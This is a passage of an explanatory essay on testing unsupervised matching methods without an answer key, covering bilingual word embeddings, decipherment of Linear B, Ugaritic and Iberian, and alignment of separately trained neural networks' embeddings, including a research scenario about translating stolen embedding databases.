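Dubossarsky and colleagues offer a better predictor. They compare the singular values of the two full sets of vectors, which describe how far each set stretches in its various directions. This comparison has a correlation of 0.53 to 0.74 with dictionary-free results. It doesn't require a dictionary, so a user with a new pair could compute it and learn something about the chance of success. Dictionaries still have an indirect role. The researchers used the first 40 singular values because that number gave slightly better results, and how large a gap is too large can be learned only from pairs that have dictionaries.

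A matching spectrum also doesn't guarantee a unique match. The three rooms in a line form a graph with Laplacian eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0. An exact copy has the same eigenvalues, so Δ is zero, but the correct mapping still ties with its mirror image.

### Names and missing words in the answer key

Conneau and colleagues made most of their test dictionaries with an internal translation tool, and dozens of later papers relied on these dictionaries. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019), in *Lost in Evaluation*, asked fluent speakers to review the dictionaries between English and German, Danish, Bulgarian, Arabic and Hindi. About a quarter of the entries were proper nouns.

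Success on names depends mostly on whether the two bodies of text mention the same people and places. On the 279 names shared by the German and Danish tests, one system got 89% right for German but 51% for Danish, although it did about equally well on the two languages otherwise. When the researchers switched to German and English vectors built from less similar texts, precision fell from 83.0 to 37.6 on names and from 69.0 to 64.0 on common nouns.

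The dictionaries also lacked many valid translations. On English–Bulgarian, one system led another by 6.7 points. The first system was marked right and the second wrong on 125 words, but for 73% of these the second had given a valid translation that the dictionary omitted, often another form of the same word. On 50 other words the first system was marked wrong and the second right, and half of those were genuine errors. The paper gives the corrected lead as 0.1 points, but its counts work out to about 0.8, which is still a small fraction of the original gap.

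This undermines rankings of similar systems based on the dictionaries. It matters less for the contrast between Spanish and Finnish, since missing translations lower scores but no plausible flaw would lower one from 82 to zero. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) notes that many entries use the same word in both languages, but these don't seem to inflate the results, since Søgaard and colleagues found lower precision on words whose translation has the same spelling. Names do inflate the scores, and they do so most where the texts match best.

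### Recovering the distant pairs

In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) criticised earlier tests for their favourable conditions and replaced the adversarial step. Their system, VecMap, makes a sorted list of each word's similarities to all the other words in its own language. English "two" and German "zwei" should have similar lists, so matching the lists gives a rough initial dictionary. VecMap then alternates between fitting a map to the dictionary and using the map to make a new dictionary. The paper reports success in every scenario tested.

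A year later, in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested VecMap on 15 languages chosen for their variety. It scored close to zero in all five runs on 87 of the 210 language pairs, counting each direction separately. It failed on every pair with Korean or Thai as the source language. The same fitting procedure never failed when it started from 500 or 1,000 known word pairs. This was the second time in two years that a claim of robustness was true of the languages first tested but failed on a different selection.

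In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) traced the failures to VecMap's first dictionary, which was too poor for the later rounds to improve. They shrank the vectors to 50 dimensions, aligned those, and used the result as the starting point for 100, 200 and finally 300 dimensions. Søgaard and colleagues had already found that 40-dimensional vectors raised English–Finnish from 0.09 to 15.33, but lowered Spanish to about 50. When shrinking the vectors, Li, Luo and colleagues also discarded the direction in which they vary most. This direction accounts for 97% of the variation in Japanese, against 6% in Spanish, and makes almost all Japanese words look alike.

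The new method scored from 13.64 to 55.53 on translation between English and each of Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai, in both directions. VecMap had scored about 1 or less on seven of those eight tests. The vectors therefore contained enough information to align these distant languages, and VecMap scored near zero because its search failed to use it.

It does less to address the worry about the next language. Li and colleagues report that shrinking alone worked for only a few languages, so they added the second step for the rest. They could tell which languages needed it because they had the dictionaries. A user could spot a lopsided cloud without a dictionary and apply this fix to a new language. But if the new language had some other peculiarity, the user might never find out that it needed a third step.

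### Languages with no dictionary to test on

In *When your Cousin has the Right Connections*, Bafna, España-Bonet and colleagues (2023) studied a target use directly, working on languages of northern India that are closely related to Hindi but have very little digital text. Even with identical words as a starting point, VecMap scored 0.0% on Bhojpuri and 1.2% on Magahi, counting a word as correct if either of its top two translations was correct.

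Their own method hides an unknown word in a sentence, for example in Bhojpuri, has a Hindi language model suggest words for the gap, and picks the suggestion spelled most like the hidden word. It scored 61% on Bhojpuri and 65% on Magahi, but copying each word unchanged scored 37% and 40%. Fewer than one in five of the suggestions that differed from the original word were correct. A manual check of 60 such suggestions for Bhojpuri gave a higher figure, with 32% correct and another 25% the right word in the wrong form.

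The researchers then released word lists of 10,000 to 12,000 entries for Awadhi, Braj and Maithili, which they could not score because they found no suitable translated text. The reason to trust these lists is that the three languages are related to Hindi in much the same way as the two languages they did score. But they had over 3 million words of text for each scored language and only 160,000 to 330,000 for each of the other three. This gap is probably not an accident, because a language with little text of any kind will usually lack translated text too. The languages that researchers can score will therefore tend to be easier than the ones they can't.

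Maithili has millions of speakers, and one of them could check a sample of the list in an afternoon. The scripts of dead languages have no native speakers who could do the same.

Aligning separate word clouds is no longer the obvious way to translate a word, because a single language model can now handle many languages. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), for example, studies how Llama models translate single words from a prompt. Developers may also train a model directly on translations, as in *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025). When a model has learned from translated text, its success does not show that a correspondence can be found without such text. Some researchers still pursue the dictionary-free task for languages with few resources, but they need a dictionary to check whether they have succeeded. For *Unsupervised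 Bilingual Lexicon Induction for Low Resource Languages* (2024), the researchers had to compile 1,562 Sinhala–English word pairs themselves to score their results.

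## Reading lost scripts with methods tested on deciphered ones

Researchers can't compile a test dictionary for a language that nobody can read, so they test decipherment programs on scripts that scholars have already deciphered and count how many of the accepted readings each program recovers. Word-vector methods are no use here because they learn from millions of words, and only a few thousand words of a lost language may survive. Decipherment programs compare spellings instead. Related languages share *cognates*, words with a common ancestor, such as English "water" and German "Wasser", and cognates tend to look alike once one knows which sign stands for which sound.

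### Ugaritic and Linear B

The program in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) takes a list of words in the lost script and a list in a known related language, with no pairs marked. It has to work out which signs match which letters and which words are cognates. Either answer would make the other fairly easy to work out, so the program alternates between the two.

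First, a neural network reads a lost word and spells out a guess at its cognate. Sounds seldom change places within a word as languages drift apart, so the researchers penalise the network for skipping about. If pₜ is the position in the lost word that the network is using when it writes letter t, the penalty is

Σₜ (pₜ − pₜ₋₁ − 1)²,

which is zero when it moves forward one sign per letter. (A Linear B sign usually stands for two Greek letters, so for that script the penalty compares positions two letters apart.)

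The program then pairs up the words. It scores each possible pair by the expected *edit distance* between the network's guess and the known word, which is the smallest number of letters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn one into the other. A standard algorithm for minimum-cost flow chooses a fixed number of pairs with the lowest total distance, using each word at most once. The network trains on these pairs in the next round.

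Ugaritic is a Semitic language of the 14th to 12th centuries BC and a close relative of Hebrew. Given 7,353 Ugaritic words and 41,263 Hebrew words, most of which had no cognate in the other list, the program identified 65.9% of the cognates correctly. An earlier program, which also had information about how Hebrew words are built, identified 60.4%. When the lists contained only cognates, accuracy rose to 93.5%. Linear B is the syllabic script that scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used to keep accounts on clay tablets in an early form of Greek. Accuracy was 84.7% on 919 Linear B words that all had a Greek counterpart. It was 67.3% when the researchers cut the Greek list to 455 proper nouns, which left about half of the Linear B words without a counterpart.

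These are good results, but the designers had supplied much of what a decipherer normally lacks. They separated the words and told the program to compare them with Greek, whereas the most surprising part of the human decipherment in 1952 was that the language was Greek. They also took the 919 pairs from a lexicon compiled after the decipherment and removed uncertain translations, so the test contained only words that scholars had matched with Greek. The tablets are much harder. Chadwick (1970), in *The Decipherment of Linear B*, estimated that, excluding fragments, at least 65% of the words on them are proper names, which are risky to identify.

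For Ugaritic, the researchers relaxed the rule about using each word once because this gave better results, which they presumably judged by the answer key. For Linear B, they restarted the program many times and kept the run that scored best on the program's own objective, which someone could also do with an unread script.

The program depends heavily on its assumptions. Its accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero without the penalty for skipping around, and to 8.6% without the flow step. The scores are therefore informative about a new script only if the same assumptions hold there. For most unread scripts, nobody knows whether a close relative exists.

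### From Gothic to Iberian

*Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, a 2020 follow-up by Luo, Hartmann and colleagues, does not require a known relative or reliable gaps between words. Its program treats some stretches of each inscription as coming from stems in the known language and leaves the rest unexplained. It also favors matches between similar sounds, so it matches b with p, which differ in only one respect, more readily than it matches either with k.

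The main test used Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read. The original texts have no spaces between words. The researchers measured how often the right match was among the program's top ten, and they varied the known language and the number of Gothic letters whose sounds the program was given.

| Known language | No sounds given | Seven letters given | All sounds given |
|---|---|---|---|
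| Proto-Germanic | 82.0% | 74.9% | 86.3% |
| Old Norse | 21.3% | 39.7% | 59.7% |
| Old English | 4.6% | 20.4% | 49.7% |

On Ugaritic, with the words separated, the new program got 77.8% right at the first attempt, compared with 65.9% for its predecessor.

The researchers then turned to Iberian, written in the Iberian peninsula from the 6th to the 1st century BC. Scholars know roughly how to pronounce it, partly from bilingual coin legends, but they can't understand it. They recognise some personal names thanks to a Latin inscription recording a grant of Roman citizenship to Iberian soldiers. Given 64 Latin name stems with accepted Iberian counterparts, the program placed the right match in its top ten 60% of the time without the sound values and 75% of the time with them. Ten stems drawn at random would include the right one about 16% of the time.

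This is a success on the target script, but only on the part that has an answer key. Latin writers had copied these names by ear, so the two spellings had not diverged over centuries as cognates do. The paper also reports the best of five runs for each setting. If the researchers chose that run by its score, a user without an answer key couldn't do the same.

To look for a relative of Iberian, the researchers tested each candidate language by measuring how much of the text the program could match at each level of confidence. The true relatives clearly led in the same test on Gothic and Ugaritic, but no candidate did for Iberian. Basque was slightly ahead, which the researchers attribute to similar sounds and a small overlap in number words. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a link with Basque.

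The only available check on this conclusion was the opinion of specialists, who favour the view that Iberian has no living relative. But specialists hold that view because nobody has found conclusive evidence of a link. Both they and the program would also have found nothing if a relative existed but was too distant to detect. The Gothic results suggest this could easily happen, since the program did badly with Old English, a known relative of Gothic, unless it had the sound values.

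The test also differed from the target in how the words were chosen, as the paper's appendix shows. The Proto-Germanic list consisted of stems with known matches in the Gothic texts, while the lists for unrelated languages were frequent words from the Book of Genesis. Part of Proto-Germanic's lead may therefore come from the choice of words. The researchers couldn't choose Basque words this way, because nobody knows which ones have Iberian matches, so they used Basque words of unknown origin. A true relative of Iberian might have stood out much less than Proto-Germanic did. A fairer test would have used frequent words for every language.

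### The tripod tablet

Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered Linear B without a computer or an answer key. He sorted the signs into a grid by which ones seemed to share a consonant or a vowel, then tried reading some words as the names of Cretan towns. With the resulting sound values, he could read other words as Greek. He announced the decipherment on BBC radio on 1 July 1952.

John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist, tested the values firmly expecting them to be wrong, according to the British Academy's memoir *John Chadwick* (2002). Instead he found Greek words with the meanings that the layout of the tablets suggested. Totals, for example, often followed a word that read *to-so*, "so much". He joined Ventris, and they finished a full account that November. But Ventris had been working from these tablets, so he could have shaped his solution to fit them.

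The American archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos in the summer of 1952, but nobody could study them until workers had cleaned them over the winter. In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the sound values on a tablet that listed pots, with a small picture beside each entry.

| Reading with Ventris's values | Greek meaning | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| ti-ri-po-de | two tripods | Three-legged cauldron, with the number 2 |
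| qe-to-ro-we | four-eared | Pot with four handles |
| ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared | Pot with three handles |
| a-no-we | without ears | Pot with no handles |

("Ear" is the regular Greek word for a pot's handle.) Blegen asked whether coincidence was excluded.

The tablet tested Ventris's mapping directly on the script he claimed to have read. A benchmark score could not have done this, because it is evidence about a new script only if that script resembles the ones in the test. The tablet test also didn't depend on how Ventris had found the values, so a lucky guess would have passed too. The values and spelling rules were already settled when Blegen applied them to the tablet. If they had been wrong, he would probably have got gibberish, or a mismatch such as the word for "three" beside a pot with four handles.

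The evidence is a little weaker than the number of matching words suggests. The words for the tripod and the three-handled pot begin with the same two signs, and would share them under any set of sound values, though a wrong set would be unlikely to turn those signs into the Greek for "three". The matches should therefore be counted by Greek element, such as "three", "four", "foot" and "ear", and there are only about half a dozen of these. Chadwick calls the odds against chance astronomical. He gives no calculation, but it's hard to disagree with him.

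The tablet also tested only part of the mapping. The words that fitted use 18 different signs, while Ventris and Chadwick had proposed values for 65. One of the 65 later turned out to be completely wrong, and it does not occur on this tablet.

### Could the Greek be a coincidence?

Arthur Beattie, a professor of Greek who had taught Chadwick, attacked the decipherment in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (1956). He argued that the script was inadequate for Greek, that some word forms were impossible and that large parts of the tablets made no sense. The spelling rules leave out many consonants, so one sign can stand for as many as seventy syllables. Ventris had cited an eight-sign word that gave a Greek name exactly, out of 200 billion possible syllable permutations. Beattie replied that "anything may happen" with so many variations.

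Another objection, from Beattie, was that the evidence could be circular, since readers did not know which words Ventris had used to fix the sign values, and those words could not count as evidence for them. Chadwick answered that this no longer mattered, because each sign recurs in many words and a wrong value would spoil the other words containing that sign. His example was a coded English message with the nouns XYZ and ZYX, the verbs XY and ZY, and the adjectives XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, the words are "god", "dog", "go", "do", "good" and "odd".

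The reply is convincing if there are enough words. With only the nouns and verbs, one could swap G and D and still get four English words of the right kind, so both readings fit equally well, as in the three rooms. Only the adjectives rule out the swap, because it would turn "good" into "doog" and "odd" into "ogg", which are not words.

Chadwick also argued that the seventy readings of a sign were not all available at once, since choosing one often rules out choices for its neighbours. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and even Pierre Chantraine, a leading expert on Greek who accepted the decipherment, thought the rules made it seem too easy to produce Greek words. The tripod tablet is a better answer, because its pictures limit which Greek words count as a success. Loose rules make it easy to find some Greek word in four signs, but finding "four-eared" beside a picture of a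 pot with four handles is still much harder.

Some details on the tablet did not fit the reading. One entry has the grammatical ending for two pots next to the number 1, which Chadwick attributed to a mistake by the scribe. That explanation could cover almost any misfit, so the entry should count slightly against the reading. The error is still small compared with the agreement on the handles.

Another critic, Young, told a story in which the names of a group of fellows, spelled by Ventris's rules, could all be read as those of Greek gods. As a crude but useful control, Palaima (2020) tried this on the names of Young and five other sceptics, and none could be read as a god's.

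In 1958 Beattie alleged that Ventris had seen the tripod tablet before settling on his solution, which would have made the tablet a weak test of it. Blegen replied that the tablet had been locked away until late July 1952, after the radio talk, and was illegible until the following year. Tracy (2018), in *The Acceptance of the Greek Solution for Linear B*, credits Blegen and the Harvard scholar Sterling Dow with significant roles in winning acceptance for the solution in North America. Dow was particularly impressed that Ventris had finished before seeing the tablet. Thompson (2019), in *The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B*, notes that Beattie never accepted the decipherment.

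### Finding three languages in signs without sounds

Fresh text is a weak test if almost any reading would pass it. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, shows this with an invented sign system that imitates the short inscriptions of the Indus civilisation. One recent proposal reads those inscriptions as Sanskrit because the resulting text can be divided into dictionary words. The invented signs stand for things such as gods, guilds and goods and have no sounds, so a program looking for a spoken language should find none.

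Raghavendra's program found sign values that let it divide 83% of the 3,000 texts completely into English words, 88% into Sanskrit words or 68% into Tamil words. When it chose the values on some texts and tried them on others, the figures were 74%, 61% and 44%. Random values gave less than 10%. With looser rules for Sanskrit that allowed optional vowels and many word endings, the program read 93% of the texts it had not trained on. It also read more than 93.5% of the inscriptions with each of six sets of values from resampled texts, but the sets agreed on only 9.3% of the signs.

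Those unseen texts were as new to the program as the tripod tablet was to Ventris, but they had no pictures to check a reading against. Any sequence of dictionary words counted as a success, whereas a reading of the tripod tablet had to match the number of handles in its pictures. The unseen texts also followed the same formulas as the training texts, so sign values that worked only because of those formulas would often work again.

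Raghavendra recommends fixing sign values and predicted meanings in advance, testing them on unseen inscriptions, comparing rival languages, checking that the sign values are stable, and predicting external archaeological facts. Raghavendra adds that computational work on Ugaritic and Linear B has met such standards. This seems to overstate what the 2019 program did, since its designers chose the language for it.

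The Indus script would be a hard target even for a much better program. *Rerouting Connection* (2025), which compares the shapes of Indus signs with those of scripts from the Tibetan-Yi corridor, counts 419 signs on 2,290 objects. The longest text has 17 signs, and the script has no accepted descendant and no known bilingual text. Similar shapes would not establish what the signs meant or how they sounded.

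For early Chinese characters, experts can at least compare a program's results on deciphered and undeciphered signs. *Towards Computational Chinese Paleography* (2026), a review, describes a model that turns images of oracle bone characters into modern characters. Its results are plausible for deciphered characters. For the others, it produces visual hints that, according to the review, are often of limited practical value to experts.

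## Matching the internal representations of separately trained networks

An answer key is easy to make for two neural networks. Anyone who can run both can give them the same text and record which internal state of one corresponds to which internal state of the other. Researchers can therefore grade a matching method on tens of thousands of items, without the doubtful entries found in the bilingual dictionaries. The methods become useful when no such key can be made, either because one network is inaccessible or because nobody has collected examples that both networks can process.

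The internal states in these tests are embeddings of whole passages, analogous to word embeddings. A text encoder turns each passage into one vector, often of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. But the coordinates depend on the encoder's design and training, and two encoders usually give the same passage vectors with no visible relation. A method that isn't told which vectors belong to the same passage must rely on which vectors lie near each other within each encoder's output.

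Matching can work only if the two networks arrange their representations similarly. Huh and colleagues (2024) conjectured in their Platonic Representation Hypothesis that networks converge on one shared geometry as they and their training data grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Koepke and colleagues (2026) argued that the agreement between image and text representations is mostly coarse. Two networks might both place kitchens far from zebras, for example, but differ in which two kitchens they place closest together. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, found the same pattern in their own measurements, but they are more optimistic about how useful coarse agreement can be.

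### Translating a stolen database

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, imagine a thief who has a database of embeddings but neither the source documents nor the encoder used to embed them. The thief also has a different encoder and tools that extract information from its vectors. If the thief could translate the stolen embeddings into that encoder's space, the tools would work on them.

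Their method, vec2vec, uses small networks that carry vectors from either space into a shared one, and from there into either space. Training has four aims:

- Discriminators should fail to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, and should also fail to tell the two encoders' vectors apart in the shared space.
- A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own should come back unchanged.
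- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and returns should also come back unchanged.
- The similarities between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

None of these aims requires paired data. Most of them seem necessary, because removing the third aim, the fourth aim or the discriminators in the shared space cut the share of correct matches from 91% to zero for one pair of encoders.

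For the main test, the researchers used passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They trained each translator on a million passages per encoder, with no passage shared between the two encoders. Then they translated new vectors and checked how often the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the other encoder's vector for the same passage. They also tested the translators on hospital records and, as a baseline, left the vectors unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for five of the twenty translations between their five main encoders.

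| Translation | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, vectors unchanged | Medical records | Medical records, vectors unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite → gte | 95% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| granite → gtr | 99% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| gtr → e5 | 84% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| stella → gtr | 100% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| e5 → gte | 100% | 100% | 60% | 98% |

Six of the twenty translations are between encoders, such as e5 and gte, that are built on the same base network. We can learn little about vec2vec from those six, because on these two tests leaving the embeddings unchanged works about as well or better. On the other fourteen, vec2vec gets 82% to 100% correct on Natural Questions but only 1% to 60% on medical records.

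The fall barely appears in another of the paper's measures. For translations from granite to gte, the average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the correct one was 0.87 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on medical records. Medical records are probably so similar that a slightly inaccurate translation lands closer to the vector of a different record. The right record still ranked 346th out of 8,192 on average, in the top 5%, so the translation usually reached the right region.

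That can be enough for a thief to guess at a patient's diagnosis. When Jha and colleagues used the translated vectors to suggest ten disease descriptions per patient, at least one was correct for 36% of patients, compared with 13% for untranslated vectors. They call the translator robust to inputs very unlike its training data, which is fair for this kind of guessing but not for identifying a record.

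Even the medical test was easier than the task facing someone who steals a hospital's database. The translator was trained on a million Wikipedia passages in each encoder's space, whereas the thief would have only vectors of hospital records. The thief would have to match these to vectors of whatever other text was available, and the paper includes no such test. In the 2018 word-translation experiments, scores fell close to zero when the two languages' texts came from different kinds of source. The stolen database would also have to be large. Vec2vec matched about 1% of passages correctly with 10,000 vectors from one encoder, and 81% with 50,000.

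### Which run to keep

Adversarial training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues trained from several random starting points and kept the best result. In an appendix, they report fifteen runs for a pair of related encoders and fifteen for an unrelated pair, counting a run as successful if it matched at least 80% of passages correctly. Fourteen runs succeeded for the related pair, and the other matched 72%. Only three succeeded for the unrelated pair.

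Counting correct matches requires the true pairs. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the best run for their main results, and if they used the pairs, a thief could not choose a run the same way. As with the Finnish word-translation runs, a thief who repeated the training often enough, at one to seven days per run, would probably get a successful run but would still have to recognise it. The paper doesn't report whether failed runs score worse on the training objectives, which can be computed without the pairs.

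The choice of settings raises the same doubt here as it does for methods that look for the factors behind images. Without tuning, the translator from gte to gtr did no better than chance. The paper does not say whether the tuning relied on true pairs.

Biologists who study single cells had this problem earlier. They can measure which genes a cell is using, or which stretches of its DNA are open, but most techniques destroy the cell, so each cell yields only one kind of measurement. To combine the two kinds, a program has to match cells in one set to similar cells in the other. A few newer techniques take both measurements from the same cell, so researchers can hide the pairing, run the program, and check its matches against the true pairs.

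The usual grade is FOSCTTM, the fraction of samples closer than the true match, which Liu and colleagues used for single cells in 2019. If f translates items from one set into the other's space, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the hidden partners among p pairs, then

FOSCTTM = (1 / p(p − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ ‖f(xᵢ) − yⱼ‖ < ‖f(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖ ],

where the bracket counts 1 if the wrong candidate yⱼ is closer than the right one. If ten of 1,000 wrong candidates beat the right one, an item contributes 0.01. A perfect map scores 0 and a random one about 0.5.

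Some studies in this field used the hidden pairs to choose their methods' settings, which makes the scores better than a user of ordinary single-cell data could expect. Demetci and colleagues (2022) gave their method, SCOT, a way to choose settings using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which needs no pairs. The benchmark is still easier than ordinary use because both measurements come from the same cells, so every cell has a partner and each cell type is equally common in both sets. Data from two separate experiments may not meet either condition.

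### Photographs and captions

Schnaus and colleagues took on a harder problem in October 2026. Their method, GeoWarP, matches a network that has seen only images with one that has seen only text. It looks for a matching T and a rotation W (or reflection) that together minimise

Σ Tᵢⱼ ‖W xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where Tᵢⱼ says how strongly image i matches caption j. Given a matching, the Procrustes calculation familiar from word translation finds the best W. Given W, a standard assignment algorithm finds the best matching. Alternating between the two from a random start usually leads nowhere, so GeoWarP begins with a rough matching of clusters, an idea it takes from Guy Dar's mini-vec2vec (2025):

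1. Draw 10,000 images and 10,000 captions at random, and sort each set into 30 clusters.
2. Pair the image clusters with the caption clusters so that the similarities among the centres agree as well as possible. Do this for 30 random draws and average the results.
3. Use the average to pair individual images with captions, and fit W to those pairs.
4. Pair up fresh samples with the help of W, fit W again, and repeat 100 times.

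The main test used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions people wrote while looking at them. The training images came from one half of the collection and the training captions from the other, so no image's own caption was in the training data. Across 21 pairs of vision and language networks, GeoWarP's average FOSCTTM was 0.154, compared with 0.223 for mini-vec2vec, while vec2vec scored close to chance.

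An error of 0.154 is large in absolute terms. The test set has 40,504 captions, so about 6,200 wrong ones typically lie closer to an image than its own caption does. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, has an error of 0.0006, or about 24 wrong captions. Schnaus and colleagues therefore claim only a coarse alignment, though it was good enough to put 47% of a set of small pictures in the right one of ten classes, where guessing would get 10%.

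Splitting COCO in half removes the pairs, but both halves still cover the same subjects in nearly the same proportions, much as Wikipedias in two languages cover the same topics. When the captions came from a different collection, which describes photographs in full paragraphs, the error rose to 0.236. The researchers attribute most of the rise to one of the three language models, whose embeddings suit short captions better than long ones. They also acknowledge that much web text doesn't describe a visible scene, which limits where the method will work.

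GeoWarP uses the same settings in every experiment and reports averages over all random seeds. In a comparison on brain scans, it reports the average result where an earlier benchmark reported the best, explaining that nobody can pick out the best seed without known pairs.

They also re-ran vec2vec in this way on Natural Questions. Its average FOSCTTM was 0.41, compared with 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP. This is roughly compatible with the near-perfect scores in the original paper, since the average would be 0.40 if four runs in five ended at chance and the fifth was perfect. However, three of the ten pairs in the re-run were of related encoders, on which vec2vec nearly always succeeded before, so the original success rates suggest an average nearer 0.28. The re-run used 250,000 passages per encoder instead of a million, which may explain part of the gap, although Jha and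 colleagues lost only seven percentage points of accuracy when they cut one encoder's share to 100,000. A user who can't tell good runs from bad should expect roughly the average score.

### A predictor that needs the pairs

GeoWarP's success varies greatly from one pair of networks to another, and Schnaus and colleagues found a good predictor of it. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, measures how far two networks agree about which items are similar. Let row i of X and row i of Y hold the two networks' vectors for the same item, after subtracting each column's average. Then

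CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two networks' tables of similarities between items are proportional.

Across the vision and language models on four caption collections, CKA accounted for 73% of the variation in GeoWarP's error. Across pairs of measurements from seven scientific fields, including galaxy images with spectra and tissue slides with gene activity, it accounted for 69%. This relationship partly reflects GeoWarP's design, because its first step pairs clusters by maximising CKA. But CKA still distinguishes cases where the method works from cases where it doesn't.

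CKA requires the rows to match. Shuffling the rows of Y changes the score but not the cloud, so only someone who already has pairs can compute it. Searching for the row order with the highest CKA would not show that the order is right, even if the maximum were high, because a wrong order can score just as well. For example, evenly spaced points on a line, like the three rooms, also match their mirror image perfectly.

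Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to align, and they list finding a score that could do so as an open problem.

### Pooling several networks

GeoWarP matches one vision network with one language network at a time. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (November 2026), Yin, Mao and colleagues pointed out that users often have several of each, which gives them a lot of information they don't have to collect. If seven vision networks all process the same images, the user knows exactly which of the networks' vectors belong together and lacks only the link between images and text.

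Their method, ConsensusAlign, joins the seven vectors for each image end to end and compresses the result to 768 numbers. It does the same with the three language networks' vectors for each text. GeoWarP's search then finds one rotation, which the researchers call a bridge, between the two pooled spaces. Because the matches within each pool are known, a short calculation turns this bridge into a separate map for every pair of networks.

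The researchers fitted each of 21 pairs of networks with five random seeds, for 105 cases, and counted a case as a failure if its FOSCTTM exceeded 0.05. On COCO, matching one pair at a time failed in 68 cases and pooling failed in none. Pooling reduced the average error from 0.146 to 0.010, not far from the 0.004 of maps fitted to true pairs. The pooled spaces also had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any individual pair (0.48 to 0.68), which suggests that pooling cancels some of each network's peculiarities.

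The threshold of 0.05 is lenient, since it lets about 2,000 captions rank above the right one. By this standard, vec2vec's translation of medical records from granite to gte would also pass, with an average rank of 346 in 8,192 (0.042), even though it put the right record first only 8% of the time.

The perfect record also depends on which networks are used. Yin and colleagues built sixteen smaller collections, each with four vision networks and two language networks drawn from the same ten. Matching failed in 414 of 1,680 cases with these collections. Of those failures, 390 came from the eight collections that included one version of the language model Qwen3 instead of the other. Someone without known pairs would have had no obvious reason to prefer the better version.

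The researchers also chose their settings on the same 40,504 COCO pairs that they used for scoring. They acknowledge this, and they tested the finished maps on 85,782 captioned web images that they had not used for any choice. The pooled maps were better than the one-pair-at-a-time maps in all 68 cases, with an average error of 0.067 compared with 0.222. But the pooled maps still exceeded the 0.05 threshold in 57 of the 68 cases. The researchers had predicted that pooling would at least halve the failures, but it did not. Much of the difficulty comes from the noisy captions, since even maps fitted to true COCO pairs exceeded the threshold in 19 cases.

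Fitting everything afresh on other data gave very uneven results:

| Data | FOSCTTM, one pair at a time | FOSCTTM, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs and captions | 0.146 | 0.010 |
| English and Chinese sentences from TED talks | 0.277 | 0.002 |
| SPC (photographs with paragraphs) | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| DCI (photographs with dense descriptions) | 0.360 | 0.357 |
| DOCCI (photographs with detailed descriptions) | 0.355 | 0.307 |
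| SPC, DCI and DOCCI combined | 0.314 | 0.024 |
| Radiology images and captions | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Molecules and text | 0.510 | 0.524 |

DCI and DOCCI are the two smallest of the three photograph collections, and combining all three solved the problem, so a lack of data probably explains those two failures. The researchers also fixed the failures by keeping the bridge from COCO and refitting only the links between each network and its pool, which gave errors of 0.041 on held-out image–text pairs from DCI and 0.034 on those from DOCCI.

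One of the better ways to get from a benchmark to a target use is to check a mapping between networks' representations on data that has pairs, then apply it to data that doesn't. This requires running the same networks on both datasets, which someone with a stolen database can't do. The new data must also be similar enough to the old for the mapping to remain correct, which the tests showed only for two sets of photographs.

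### When the wrong map scores higher

The failures on radiology and molecules are more troubling. The search tries to maximise the key-free score, which here is the average similarity between matched items after the rotation. On both datasets, the wrong maps that the search found scored higher than maps fitted to the true pairs, so searching longer for a higher score would not have helped.

On radiology images, choosing the higher-scoring map would reject the one fitted to true pairs. This is worse than the tie in the three rooms, where a guess between the two best mappings was right half the time.

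Yin and colleagues found both problems on COCO when they compared failed maps with the pooled maps for the same networks. The pooled map scored higher in 44 of 48 failures with a FOSCTTM between 0.05 and 0.3. In those 44, the search had missed a map that was better by its own score, as VecMap's search had missed good maps between distant languages. In 15 of 17 failures with a FOSCTTM above 0.3, the failed map scored higher, and all 15 involved the same vision network, iBOT-B.

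Running a method several times and keeping the run with the best key-free score is reasonable if the search is the only problem. But when Yin and colleagues ran four shorter searches for each pair of networks and kept the highest-scoring one, the number of failures fell only from 68 to 65. Pooling, which changed the spaces themselves, helped far more. Searches from a single starting point failed in 3 of 105 cases in the pooled spaces, compared with 58 of 63 for individual pairs.

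Pooling did not make other methods reliable, though. The researchers tried six other ways of finding the map between the pooled spaces, including vec2vec and mini-vec2vec. The best, mini-vec2vec, failed in 94 of 105 cases.

### An alarm set on COCO

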